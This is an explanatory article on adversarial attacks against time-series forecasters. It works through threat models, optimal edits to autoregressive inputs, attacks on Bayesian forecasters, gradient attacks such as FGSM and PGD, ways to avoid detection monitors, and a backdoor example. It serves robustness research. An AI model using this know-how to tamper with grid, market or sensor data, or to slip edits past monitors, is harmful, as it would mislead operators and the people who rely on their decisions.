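# Adversarial attacks on time-series forecasting models: altering the input and altering the environment

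## How a forecast is made and where it can be attacked

In an adversarial attack on a time-series forecasting model, someone deliberately changes the data behind a forecast to make the forecast inaccurate or to get a particular result. A time series is a sequence of values at regular intervals, such as a household's hourly electricity use or a city's daily high temperature. A forecasting model, or forecaster, predicts later values of the series from earlier ones. Grid operators, shops and traders act on these predictions, so an attacker who changes a prediction can sometimes change what they do.

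Much of the research grew out of work on image classifiers. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) recounts that early attacks on forecasters treated a time series as a one-dimensional image and altered its numbers like pixels. A time series usually has a longer route to the model than an image file does. Something happens in the world, an instrument measures it, a computer stores the measurement, and then the model reads it. An attacker can interfere at any of these stages. *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment* (Chen and Zhu, 2019) studies an attacker who leaves the data alone and changes the world they describe.

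### From the environment to a decision

For electricity demand, *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) traces in some detail the route the data take. The true amount of power a house draws at a given time, such as six in the evening, is the state, x(t). The environment is the process that generates the state, which here includes the household, its appliances, and the weather and habits that drive their use. A smart meter measures the state and sends a reading, z(t), to a local control centre, which collects and stores the readings of many meters.

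To make a forecast, software at the centre passes the most recent stretch of the record, the input window, to the forecaster. The forecaster returns predictions for a fixed number of steps ahead, the horizon. These go to a virtual power plant, an operator that pools many small generators and batteries and trades on the electricity market as if they were one station. The operator uses the forecast to place its orders and dispatch its batteries. A wrong forecast can lead to bad market orders and needless load shedding, which means cutting off customers to keep the grid in balance.

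The forecaster receives only z(t), not x(t). When the meter works properly, the two agree apart from a little noise, and every later step depends on that agreement.

### What the forecaster does with the window

One of the simplest forecasters in wide use is the autoregressive model of order p, or AR(p). It predicts the next value as a constant plus a weighted sum of the last p readings:

y(t+1|t) = c₀ + c₁·z(t) + c₂·z(t−1) + … + cₚ·z(t−p+1)

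The notation y(t+1|t) means the forecast, made at time t, of the value at time t+1. The coefficients c₀ to cₚ come from fitting the model to past data. To forecast further ahead, the model uses y(t+1|t) as if it were a reading. It puts y(t+1|t) in the place of z(t), moves every older value back one place, drops the oldest, and computes y(t+2|t) with the same coefficients. It repeats this until it reaches the horizon.

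An example from Chen and Zhu shows how this recursion carries a false reading forward. Their environment follows x(t+1) = 1 + 0.5·x(t) plus noise. Their forecaster uses 0.9 + 0.6·z(t), which is close to the true rule but not exact, as is usual for a fitted model. If the latest reading is 2, the forecasts for the next three steps are 2.1, 2.16 and 2.196. They approach 2.25, because an AR(1) model with constant c and coefficient φ settles at c/(1−φ) when φ lies between −1 and 1 (MathWorld). If an attacker raises the latest reading from 2 to 3, the forecasts become 2.7, 2.52 and 2.412, which are too high by 0.6, 0.36 and 0.216. One false reading changes every step of the forecast, but in this model the effect is multiplied by 0.6 at each step. An attacker who wants to change a distant step therefore has to alter the reading by more or keep altering new readings. With more than one lag, the coefficients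 also determine which of the last p readings is most worth altering.

A neural forecaster replaces the weighted sum with a learned function that may have millions of parameters. Su and colleagues write it as a mapping from a window of L past steps, each holding D variables, to a forecast of H future steps. In this form the network produces the whole horizon in one go and has no need to feed its predictions back in, although some neural designs still do. Training looks for the parameters that make the error on past data small, and the usual measure of error is the mean squared error:

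MSE = (1/H) · [(ŷ(1) − y(1))² + … + (ŷ(H) − y(H))²]

Here ŷ(h) is the forecast for step h and y(h) is the value that actually occurs. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so one miss of 4 counts as much as sixteen misses of 1. Many papers report the square root of this number, the RMSE, because it is in the units of the series. An attacker who only wants a bad forecast can use the same formula to search for the change that makes the error large. Gradient methods such as the fast gradient sign method do this by computing, for each number in the window, whether raising or lowering it increases the error.

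A probabilistic forecaster returns a range or a whole distribution instead of one number. It might put tomorrow's demand between 40 and 55 megawatts with 90% probability. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) builds such a range by fitting a low and a high quantile, then correcting the pair on held-out data so that the range covers the true value as often as it should. An attacker can falsify the range's width as well as its centre, and a range that is far too narrow can do harm even when its centre is about right. An attacker can also use the width to choose when to attack, as the INTARG attack does.

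Many kinds of forecasting model are possible targets. Shi and colleagues list statistical methods such as ARIMA (an extension of the autoregressive model) and exponential smoothing, followed by neural networks, Transformers and, most recently, time-series language models such as TimeGPT and TimesFM, which can forecast a series with few or no examples from it.

### Four places to intervene

**The environment.** An environment attack changes the state itself. Chen and Zhu, who call it a state attack, add the attacker's push u(t) to the random disturbance w(t) that the environment undergoes anyway:

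x(t+1) = f(x(t), …, x(t−q+1), u(t) + w(t))

The function f describes how the environment evolves from its last q states. A factory owner attacks at this point by running the machines all night so that the grid operator will forecast high demand for the next day. The meter works correctly and every stored number is true. The change in demand can also carry over into later states, changing the values the forecaster is supposed to predict. A forecast can therefore shift a long way in the attacker's favour without becoming much less accurate.

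**The measurement.** A measurement attack leaves the state alone and falsifies the reading:

z(t) = x(t) + a(t)

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) represents a corrupted data stream as the true value plus an attack signal. Warming a thermometer with a hairdryer would add such a signal, and something like this may have happened in Paris. The French weather service filed a police complaint in April 2026 after sudden temperature spikes at Charles de Gaulle airport on two days when bettors had won money on such readings, according to *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026). Weather enthusiasts suggested a hairdryer, but the cause was unconfirmed. The betting site settled its contracts directly from the readings, according to The Straits Times' *France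 probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, so no forecasting model was involved.

The hairdryer example also shows why the state must be defined before an attack can be classified. The hot air is real, and the thermometer measures it correctly. This is a measurement attack only because the state of interest is the temperature of the city, which a hairdryer does not change. If the state were defined as the temperature of the air touching the sensor, the same act would be an environment attack.

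**The input window.** An input attack alters the recorded values on their way into the model. If the window at time t is the list of the last L readings, the forecaster receives

window(t) + δ(t), where window(t) = (z(t−L+1), …, z(t))

and δ(t) is a list of L changes, one for each step. An employee who edits last week's sales figures just before the ordering software reads them is making an input attack. On paper δ(t) can alter all L values at once, including those from days ago, and can alter them differently for the next forecast. An attacker at the sensor has much less freedom. That attacker can falsify a reading only at the moment of measurement, and the same false reading then sits in every later window that includes it. Su and colleagues make this their main complaint about earlier attacks: a value, once observed, becomes part of a fixed history.

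**The training data.** Poisoning alters the training data before the model is fitted. If a supplier adds invented orders to several years of sales history that a shop later uses to fit its model, this changes the model's coefficients and potentially every forecast it makes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes poisoning from evasion, its term for altering the inputs to a trained model.

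### Five questions about the attacker

A threat model describes what the attacker knows and can do. NIST classifies attacks by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, while Chen and Zhu use three headings: knowledge, goal and action. For forecasting models, five questions are useful: what the attacker knows, what they want, where they gain access, when they must act, and how much they may change.

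In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the inside of the model. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta, 2024) lists this knowledge as the model's inputs, targets and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most watch the model's outputs or submit inputs and see the results. Assumptions vary widely within each label. Chen and Zhu's white-box attacker also knows f, the rule that governs the environment, which is a strong assumption for an economy or the weather. Their black-box attacker knows neither f nor the forecaster and must estimate both from observations. Anand and Pappas give the attacker the forecaster, the historical data, and the alarm system with its threshold. They acknowledge that a real attacker may have none of this, but assume it to prepare for the worst case. Shi and colleagues' attacker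 can query the forecaster and knows roughly how the defence works, but not its calibrated settings.

**Goal.** An untargeted attack aims for error in any direction, while a targeted attack aims for a chosen forecast. Chen and Zhu define the target as a reference value for each pair of times that matters to the attacker, the time when a forecast is made and the time it predicts. The attacker may care about each day's forecast for the next day, or about every forecast for one final day. Success at one goal does not guarantee success at the other. For example, an attack that doubles the average error by pushing the forecast up on Monday and down on Tuesday is useless to a trader who needs it to rise on both days. Other goals fall between the two, such as at the smart-meter level, where Shi and colleagues assume an attacker who needs only to push the forecast outside the operator's tolerance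 band.

**Point of access.** An attacker can alter the environment, the measurements, the input window or the training data, and some attacks need access to two of these. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor attack in which the attacker controls the training and builds a hidden response into the forecaster, then triggers it later by writing a short pattern into a few input variables. NIST notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data.

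Chen and Zhu distinguish batch attacks, which alter any number of data points at once, from sequential attacks, which proceed step by step as the series unfolds. A sequential attacker has to choose each change without knowing the future noise. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues object that most robustness studies of forecasters assume the attacker has access to the full history. Operators tend to keep that history in secure systems, and an attacker who waits for all the data to arrive is too late to affect the decision that the forecast was for. Their attacker uses a recent window of data and decides whether to alter each new value as it comes in.

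**Budget.** Most machine-learning papers cap the size of the change. Su and colleagues keep the norm of δ below a threshold ε, usually using the maximum norm, so that no single value moves by more than ε. INTARG also limits the share of time steps that can be changed, to under 10% in its experiments, and Shi and colleagues let the attacker control only some of the meters. Chen and Zhu allow a push u(t) of any size, but they add a penalty of λ·u(t)² for each push to the penalty for missing the target, so a larger push is worthwhile only if it brings the result sufficiently closer to the target.

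Anand and Pappas limit attacks by detectability instead of size. The attacker may do anything that does not raise a given detector's alarm rate above its normal false-alarm rate. They argue that real attackers worry about getting caught, not about an arbitrary cap on energy. That seems right for many settings, and their limit allows some attacks that a cap would exclude. In a linear version of their forecaster with certain unstable properties, an attacker can drive the model's internal values very high while the detector's statistic stays close to zero. However, the limit is only as strict as the detector, so a result against one detector may not hold against another.

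Papers do not always make clear where an attacker would gain access, which matters most for whether anyone could carry out the attack. An attack on "the input" can mean changes that would require very different kinds of break-in. Krishan and colleagues say in their abstract that their attacks "poison the inputs to the training process", but their experiments alter the test inputs of an already trained model, which is evasion in NIST's terms. Xiang and colleagues allow their trigger to enter through a few tampered sensors, spoofed readings in transit, or a compromised upstream feed. The mathematics is the same for all three, but tampering may require someone to reach each meter, while one intrusion into a feed could expose every variable it carries. NIST's own category of "testing data control" would cover both a hacked database and a heated thermometer. A measured rise in error under some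 δ shows how sensitive the forecaster is to that δ, but not what access an attacker would need to introduce it.

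## Altering the recent record fed to linear and Bayesian forecasters

An attacker who can edit the input window of a linear forecaster can often calculate the best edit exactly. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016) showed how in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*. In their example, Bob forecasts with an autoregressive model of order d whose coefficients are fixed, and Alice alters the last d values before his software reads them. She wants to bring his forecasts as close as possible to a target series she has chosen. Despite the paper's title, this is an input attack and not poisoning as NIST defines it, because Alice never touches the data from which Bob learned the coefficients. The paper compares her to a spammer who rewords a message to get past a filter that has finished learning.

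Alice sees the whole window before she changes any of it, so she can alter the oldest value based on the newest. This setting fits someone who misreports past figures, or "cooks the books", as the authors put it.

### Why the best edit is easy to find

In their running example Bob uses Monday's and Tuesday's values to forecast Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. His model puts a weight of 0.5 on the latest value and −0.6 on the one before it. If Monday is 1 and Tuesday is 2, he forecasts 0.4, −1 and −0.74. Substituting each forecast into the next gives all three in terms of the two recorded values, M and T:

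Wednesday = −0.6·M + 0.5·T

Thursday = −0.3·M − 0.35·T

Friday = 0.21·M − 0.475·T

Feeding the forecasts back in only changes the weights on M and T, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. This holds for any number of lags and any horizon. If A is the matrix of these weights and Alice adds a list of changes δ to the window, the forecasts shift by A·δ. The shift does not depend on the values already in the window, so she can compute A once and reuse it every day.

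Suppose Alice only cares about making Friday's forecast 0, which means raising it by 0.74. If we measure the size of an edit by the sum of the squared changes, the smallest edit that works changes Monday and Tuesday in proportion to their weights in Friday's forecast. She adds 0.576 to Monday and subtracts 1.303 from Tuesday. With this edit, Bob also forecasts −0.597 for Wednesday and −0.717 for Thursday, which Alice has to accept.

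With several target days and a price on each change, her problem is to choose δ so as to minimise

(f + Aδ − τ)ᵀ W (f + Aδ − τ) + λ·δᵀHδ

Here f is the list of Bob's honest forecasts and τ is the list of Alice's targets. The matrix W holds the importance of each forecast day to her, H holds the cost of altering each value, and λ sets how much cost matters overall. Neither term can curve downwards, so the sum is shaped like a bowl. This is what makes the problem convex: a search that finds a low point from which no small step improves has found the lowest point there is. Provided the matrix in brackets can be inverted, setting the slope to zero gives the answer directly:

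δ = (AᵀWA + λH)⁻¹ AᵀW(τ − f)

Alfeld and colleagues print 2λ here instead of λ because they drop a factor of two when they expand the first term. The slip only changes the scale of λ. In the Friday example, Alice stops about halfway when λ is 0.27, at a forecast of −0.37.

The attacker may face hard limits on her changes instead of a penalty for making them. Alfeld and colleagues describe a hacker whose botnet (a network of hijacked computers) can add up to a fixed number of false visits to a website each day but cannot remove real ones, and a trader with a limited total to spread over the window. These limits are linear inequalities, so the problem stays convex and standard quadratic programming software can solve it. The kind of limit also matters. An attacker who can only add to Bob's two values cannot lower Tuesday's, so she has to raise Friday's forecast by adding to Monday's, and each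 unit she adds raises the forecast by 0.21. She cannot raise Thursday's forecast at all, because both of its weights are negative.

Alice cannot reach some targets even with no limit on her edits. Bob's forecast for Friday always equals 0.5 times Thursday's minus 0.6 times Wednesday's, so if he forecasts 1 for Wednesday and 10 for Thursday, his forecast for Friday must be 4.4. No edit can make the three forecasts 1, 10 and 10. Alfeld and colleagues call the gap between Alice's target and the nearest reachable forecast her "disappointment".

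Alice also needs Bob's coefficients, which are not hard to get if his model is linear. If she sees his three forecasts, knows Tuesday's value and knows that he uses two lags, she has two linear equations in the two unknown coefficients. Keeping the model secret therefore gives little protection to anyone who publishes its forecasts.

Two of the paper's examples fit this mathematics badly because the attacker acts on the environment and cannot change what happened on past days. The botnet generates actual page requests, and a paper mill that turns on heaters to raise its electricity use changes real demand. Alfeld and colleagues left the attacker who must act day by day for later work, noting that such an attacker can do no better than Alice. Chen and Zhu took up the day-by-day problem as one of optimal control.

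### How much the optimal attack gained

Alfeld and colleagues compared the optimal attack with two crude ones. The random attack tries 100 arbitrary edits and keeps the best. The greedy attack finds the best change to the most recent value alone, keeps that change, then does the same for each earlier value in the window, working backward.

They first drew four random models with five lags and gave each 1,000 random targets over a horizon of seven steps, allowing no value to move by more than a third. The models were weakly stationary, meaning the mean and covariance of the series do not change over time. Results varied considerably between models. Greedy tended to do better on one and Random on another, and the researchers acknowledge that the optimal attack's gain over either was unclear. In a broader test, with 1,000 different models and one target each, both crude attacks did much worse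 than the optimal one, and Greedy beat Random only slightly. Alfeld and colleagues present these results as plots of distributions, leaving the worst 5% of cases out of the comparison, so they give no single figure for the optimal attack's advantage.

Their real data were US natural gas prices for 2014. They fitted a five-lag model to the centred prices and forecast ten days ahead. One attacker wanted peaks of 0.15 on the fifth and tenth days, and another wanted dips of the same size. Each could add a total of 0.1 to the five recorded prices and could not subtract anything. The first attacker came very close to the best reachable forecast and got both peaks. The second got the dip on the tenth day but did less well on the fifth. They attributed this to the limits on that attacker's edits. They meant the two target days to count ten times as much as the others, but the printed weights favour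 the first and tenth days. This is probably a misprint, but if the experiment used those weights, the attacker had little reason to pursue the fifth-day dip, which may also explain the weaker result.

In a last test on the gas model, with 1,000 different targets and a cap on each day's change, Greedy came close to the optimal attack even when the cap was loose. An attacker could therefore have achieved most of the optimal attack's effect on that model with calculations simple enough for a spreadsheet. However, this result covers only one model of one year's prices, and the experiments do not test whether anyone would have noticed the edits or traded differently because of them.

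### When any wrong forecast will do

Alice may have no target and only want to push Bob's forecasts far from where they were. Alfeld and colleagues call this a repulsive attack and write that similar methods would find it. But the problem is harder, because she now wants the highest point on the bowl that her limits allow, and there can be many separate high points along the edge.

Anand and Pappas solve one case exactly. If the forecaster is linear and the squared changes may add up to at most 1, the worst edit is in the direction that A stretches most (its leading right singular vector), and it shifts the forecasts by A's largest singular value. For Bob's model, this means adding 0.64 to Monday and subtracting 0.77 from Tuesday, or the reverse, which moves the three forecasts by a combined distance of 0.92. Anand and Pappas also show that when a forecaster feeds its predictions back to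 itself and that feedback is unstable, their bound on the damage grows exponentially with the horizon. In their synthetic tests, Alfeld and colleagues used only weakly stationary models, in which the influence of an old value fades.

The worst edit is harder to find when each value has its own cap. It then lies at a corner of the allowed region, where every value is at its upper or lower limit. Five lags give 32 corners, and a laptop can try them all. The electricity forecaster that Anand and Pappas test reads 84 hours of data, which gives about 2 × 10²⁵ corners, too many to try.

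Caballero, LaRosa and colleagues (2024), in *Indiscriminate Disruption of Conditional Inference on Multivariate Gaussians*, study when an attack is easy or hard to compute. Their attacker wants to change a decision-maker's beliefs as much as possible while keeping the false data probable under the decision-maker's own model. They measure this change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When the attacker gives most of the weight to plausibility, the problem is convex and therefore easy to solve. As the weight shifts towards disruption, the problem stops being convex, and in general no efficient method for solving it exactly is known. In an example with Arizona house prices, their test could guarantee convexity only when disruption had less than 0.004% of the weight. Commercial software still found a good attack on the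 eleven recorded prices in under a second, so the theoretical difficulty would not protect a forecaster with a short window of data.

The same method works on a linear state-space model, the kind used in the Kalman filter, which estimates a moving object's position and speed from noisy readings. Caballero and colleagues let the attacker alter eleven position readings by up to 10%. When the attacker weighted disruption and plausibility equally, the false readings implied roughly the right speed along the wrong track. With 90% of the weight on disruption, they implied roughly the right track at too low a speed. The two patterns swapped when the cap rose to 50%, so an attacker who aims only for disruption cannot choose which error the victim makes.

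### False data in a Bayesian forecaster

A Bayesian dynamic model keeps a probability distribution over the current level of a series and updates it with each new observation. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (Naveiro, 2021) develops an attack on these models.

One model that Naveiro cites, from *Scalable Bayesian modeling, monitoring and analysis of dynamic network flow data* (2016), shows how a false observation enters. It treats the number of visitors arriving at a web page in each period as a Poisson count around an unknown level. The forecaster's belief about that level is a gamma distribution with shape r and rate c, so its best estimate is r/c. Before each new count x, the forecaster multiplies r and c by a discount factor b, slightly below 1, because old information goes stale. The new estimate is

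(b·r + x) / (b·c + 1)

With b = 0.9, r = 1,000 and c = 10, the estimate is 100 visitors. A true count of 100 leaves it unchanged, and a count falsified to 110 raises it to 101. If the true count stays at 100 and the attacker adds 10 to each of the next ten counts, the estimate climbs to about 106.5. A false value's weight shrinks by a tenth at each step but never reaches zero, whereas in an autoregressive model of order p the value drops out of the window after p steps.

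The estimate is still a weighted sum of the counts, so an attacker who wants a particular estimate faces much the same easy problem as Alice. How the attack affects the forecast's width depends on the model. In this one, a higher estimate widens the forecast, because Poisson counts vary more when their level is high. Caballero and colleagues show that in a joint Gaussian model with known variances, false data move the centre of the forecast but do not change its width.

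Naveiro's attacker, however, cares about what the defender does with the forecast. The defender has a distribution over future values and picks the action with the highest expected utility under it. The attacker alters the observations so that this action becomes one that suits the attacker. The attacker has full knowledge, so only the defender faces uncertainty. Aiming for a particular action can be quite different from aiming for a particular forecast. If an advertiser buys space on a page only when it expects at least 110 visitors, raising the forecast from 100 to 109 doesn't change its decision, but raising it to 110 does.

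Experiments on related models give some idea of how much Naveiro's assumption of full knowledge matters. In the house-price example, Caballero and colleagues also tested an attacker with only a rough belief about the victim's model. When that belief was right on average, the attack did about as much damage as one with full knowledge (a divergence of roughly 257, against 255). When the attacker believed average prices were twice their true level, the divergence fell to 38, below the 109 that random noise achieved. In *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) attacked Bayesian regression, which does not involve time series. Their attacker tried to push a wine's predicted market value to 3 by misreporting its chemistry. Not knowing the design of the victim's neural network made almost no difference. The attacker missed the target by 0.73 with only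 a third of the training data, and by 1.36 with only the seven least informative of the eleven measurements.

### Small changes that add up

Naveiro also objects to budgets that limit only the size of the changes. Many small changes in the same direction can each stay within the cap but together look like a structural change in the series, which could expose the attack.

Bayesian forecasters have had tools for spotting such changes for decades. *Monitoring and adaptation in Bayesian forecasting models* (West and Harrison, 1986) describes a method that tracks how well a model predicts, rejects outliers and adapts when the series shifts abruptly. Naveiro uses a cumulative Bayes factor, which divides each observation's probability under the routine model by its probability under an alternative, then multiplies these ratios over a run of observations. A low product is evidence that something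 has changed.

If the alternative is that the level has risen by one standard deviation, a reading one standard deviation above the forecast has a ratio of 0.61. Such a reading is ordinary, but six consecutive ones bring the product down to 0.05, or twenty to one in favour of a change. If the attacker instead alternates between one standard deviation up and one down, each pair multiplies the product by 2.7, strengthening the evidence for the routine model. A cap on size does not distinguish between these attacks because their individual changes are equally large.

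That calculation assumes that forecasts don't change as the false readings arrive, but many forecasters adapt. In the web-page example, steadily adding 10 visitors causes a forecast error of 10 at first, then 9, then 8.1, as the estimate moves towards the false level. For some series, shifting every reading in the same direction is harder to detect than alternating directions. Suppose each value is expected to be 0.9 times the last. Raising every reading by 1 causes one error of 1 and then errors of 0.1, whereas alternating between +1 and −1 causes an error of 1.9 at every step after the first. A run of forecast errors reveals an attack, and the same edits produce different errors in different models.

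An alarm may end the attack if it prompts someone to check the data, but it can also help the attacker. If the software responds automatically by giving old data less weight, as forecasters do to keep up with a real change, the forecast may move to the false level faster than it would have without a monitor.

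## Gradient and query attacks on neural forecasters

Alice could reuse one matrix every day because Bob's forecaster was linear. With a neural forecaster, the effect of an edit depends on the values already in the window. One more degree in last night's temperature may raise predicted electricity demand on a warm evening and lower it on a cold one, so the attacker must recalculate the effect for each window. Attackers usually do this with the gradient, which gives the rate at which the forecast error changes as each number in the window increases. Software for training neural networks computes gradients with respect to the network's parameters, and anyone with a copy of the model can use it to compute gradients with respect to the inputs.

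### One signed step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in 2014 as an attack on image classifiers. To apply it to forecasting, Su and colleagues explain, researchers put the input window in place of the image and the mean squared error in place of the classification loss. The change to the window is then

δ = ε · sign(∇L)

Here L is the mean squared error between the forecast ŷ and the true future y, and ∇L contains its gradient with respect to each value in the window. The sign function turns each gradient into +1, −1 or 0, so every value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε in the direction that increases the error.

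A network with one hidden unit is enough to show the calculation. It reads two values, z₁ and z₂, and forecasts the next one:

ŷ = z₂ + 0.5 · max(0, z₂ − z₁)

This model predicts a further rise half as large if the series has just risen, and no change if it has just fallen. Suppose the readings are 10 and 12 and the true next value is 12.5. The forecast is 13, so the error is 0.5 and the loss is 0.25. The gradient of the loss is 2 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.5 for z₁ and 2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.5 for z₂. With ε = 0.4, FGSM therefore lowers the first reading to 9.6 and raises the second to 12.4. The forecast becomes 12.4 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 13.8, so the error grows from 0.5 to 1.3 and the loss from 0.25 to 1.69.

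The second reading matters three times as much as the first, but both move by 0.4 because the cap applies to each value separately and the attacker gains nothing by using less than the full cap. FGSM therefore picks one corner of the allowed region. For a linear model that forecasts a single step, this is the worst corner, and FGSM finds it with one gradient calculation instead of searching every combination of highs and lows. For a neural network, FGSM is not guaranteed to find the worst corner.

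### Repeated steps

Suppose the readings are z₁ = 12 and z₂ = 11.8, and the true next value is 11.5. The series has fallen, so the hidden unit is off, the forecast is 11.8 and the gradient for z₁ is zero. FGSM therefore leaves z₁ unchanged and raises z₂ to 12.2, which gives a forecast of 12.3. This edit switches the hidden unit on, so lowering z₁ would now increase the error further. FGSM doesn't lower it because it computes the gradient only once, before the edit.

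The basic iterative method (BIM) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each one:

δₖ₊₁ = clip(δₖ + α · sign(∇L at window + δₖ), −ε, ε)

If a value has moved by more than ε, the clip function moves it back to the ε limit. With α = 0.1, BIM raises z₂ until the unit switches on, then starts lowering z₁. After seven steps, the readings are 11.6 and 12.2 and the forecast is 12.5. The error is 1.0, compared with 0.8 for FGSM.

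Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the same steps from a random starting point within the cap, which makes it less likely to get stuck at a poor local maximum. The momentum method, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total of past gradients and follows the sign of that total:

mₖ₊₁ = μ · mₖ + gₖ / ‖gₖ‖₁

Here gₖ is the current gradient, ‖gₖ‖₁ is the sum of its absolute values, and μ sets how much of the old total carries over. Momentum smooths out changes in direction and was intended to make the resulting edits work on other models too.

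Taking more steps does not always make an attack more damaging. Su and colleagues attacked TimesNet, a convolutional forecaster, on road-traffic data, altering each window independently and letting each value change by up to 10%. Single-step FGSM raised the mean squared error by 85.88%, as did the iterative attacks BIM and MI-FGSM, while PGD, also iterative, raised it by 59.57%. The settings probably explain this. Each iterative attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the 10% limit, which is just enough to move a value from its original level to the limit if every step goes in the same direction. If the gradient signs never changed, BIM would produce the same edit as FGSM, while PGD with a random start would on average move values three-quarters of the way to the limit. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Learn from Adversarial Examples* that BIM with 200 steps did more damage than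 FGSM to some forecasters of German electricity use, but almost the same damage on most of their other data.

Most early work used these image methods. In 2020, Mode and Hoque used FGSM and BIM against convolutional and recurrent networks that forecast Google's share price and household electricity use. Krishan and colleagues later ran the same two attacks on recurrent networks that predicted household power and the remaining life of hard disks. Their electricity forecaster read only one day of data at a time, so the attack had no pattern over time to exploit. Govindarajulu and colleagues (2023) used targeted attacks, which changed the size, direction or timing of a forecast. These papers established that neural forecasters are vulnerable, but newer attacks have superseded their methods, and FGSM and PGD are now used mainly as baselines. More recent tests also use stronger forecasters, such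 as Transformers.

### The missing future

The loss in all of these formulas depends on y, the true value of the quantity being forecast. An image attacker can see that a picture shows a cat, but nobody knows tomorrow's demand when the forecast is made. Su and colleagues use the true future from their test data as y. This is a fair test of how fragile a model is, but it gives the attacker information that no real attacker has.

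With a squared error, the gradient is zero at the first step if the attacker replaces y with the model's own clean forecast, the obvious substitute because a good forecast is close to the truth. In the example with readings of 10 and 12, the clean forecast is 13, so using it in place of y makes the error and both gradients zero. FGSM and BIM then leave the input unchanged.

*Practical Adversarial Attacks on Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting Models* (Liu, Liu and Jiang, 2022) adds a small random number, between −ε/10 and ε/10, to each clean forecast and uses the result as a surrogate label. This makes the gradient nonzero, but the sign of the random number determines the direction of the attack. If the label in the example is 12.98, FGSM pushes the forecast up to 13.8, as before. If the label is 13.02, FGSM pushes it down to 12.2. Since the true value is 12.5, the downward attack reduces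 the error from 0.5 to 0.3.

Over many forecasts, pushes that happen to move the forecast toward the true value partly offset those that move it away, but a large enough push increases the error in either direction. Liu, Liu and Jiang altered the readings of 10% of the sensors in a traffic network and raised the forecaster's mean absolute error from 1.975 to 6.133. They call this a 67.8% drop in performance because they divide the increase by the error under attack. Su and colleagues divide by the clean error, which would make the increase 211%. When Liu, Liu and Jiang gave the attacker the true future, the drop was 68.65% by their measure, hardly more than with the surrogate label. If the two results come from comparable runs, a strong attacker loses little by not knowing the future. The attacker in their main experiments may not have the latest readings in time either, and estimates them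 from earlier ones.

The substitute also affects how researchers measure success. *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?* (2025) defines an untargeted attack as one that moves the forecast far from the model's raw output. By that definition, the downward push in the example succeeds because it moves the forecast by 0.8, even though it gives the operator a better forecast. Researchers can use this distance to measure how unstable the model is, but they need to compare the forecast with what later happened to tell whether the attack did harm.

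### Choosing a direction, a slope and a moment

An attacker who doesn't know the true future values can choose in advance whether to push the forecast up or down. Jiao and colleagues (2024), who attacked wind-power forecasts, maximise or minimise the forecast itself. They train one small classifier to pick which windows are worth attacking and another to predict which direction will do more damage. A consistent direction may also do more damage over a long horizon, since a squared-error attack can push Monday's forecast up and Tuesday's down, and the edits that help one may hinder the other. In Su and colleagues' test on TimesNet, the method of Jiao and colleagues raised the error by 105.25%, compared with 85.88% for FGSM and 103.66% for an attack by Wu and colleagues (2022) that uses absolute error instead of squared error.

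For a trader, moving the whole forecast up may not be enough. Luszczynski (2025), in *Targeted Manipulation*, argues that a buyer looks at the trend, which stays the same if every predicted price rises by a dollar, and that writing out a full target series for every stock is impractical. Luszczynski therefore puts the slope of the forecast, m, directly into the loss:

loss = c · exp(−t · d · m)

The attacker minimises this function. Setting t to 1 rewards a rising forecast, and setting it to −1 rewards a falling one. The constants c and d set the strength of the penalty. One version of the attack uses the slope between the first and last predicted prices, which leaves the middle of the forecast largely unchanged. The other uses the slope of the line of best fit, which tilts the whole forecast. Neither version needs the true future prices. Luszczynski trained N-HiTS, a neural network, on 360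 stocks to forecast 20 days from the previous 100. Both attacks could double the slope of its forecasts.

N-HiTS took rolling averages, volatility and returns as inputs along with the price, and the attack recomputed these features from the false price at each step. If an attacker edited only the price column of a stored table, the prices would no longer match the averages beside them, and a simple check could find the mismatch.

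FGSM's edits are also easy to see on a chart. Every value moves by the full ε, so neighbours that move in opposite directions end up 2ε further apart or closer together, and the series looks jagged. Pialla and colleagues add a roughness penalty to BIM. Shen and Li (2025) keep the altered window similar to the original by cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. This measure can be insensitive to changes when a series has a high average. For example, changing two readings of 100 to 105 and 95 still leaves a similarity of about 0.999.

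An attacker can also attract less attention by altering fewer values. Wu and colleagues compute a full set of edits, then mask each time step to see how much it matters, and keep the edits only at the most important steps. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues attack only when the forecaster is confident and the expected error is large. Their attack multiplied the prediction error by up to 2.42.

### Fre-CW and the frequency domain

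A Fourier transform describes a series as a sum of waves of different frequencies. In hourly electricity data, one wave repeats each day and another each week, while fast waves describe sudden jumps. Forecasters tend to learn the slow waves well and the fast ones badly. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this imbalance in a targeted attack.

They start from Carlini and Wagner's image attack (C&W), which doesn't take signed steps but lets a standard optimiser adjust the altered input directly. In their version for forecasting, the optimiser minimises the size of the edit plus the squared distance between the forecast and a target τ:

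L_time = ‖δ‖₂ + MSE(forecast, τ)

Fre-CW adds a second loss, in which F is the normalised Fourier transform:

L_freq = |F(window + δ) − F(window)| + |F(forecast) − F(τ)|

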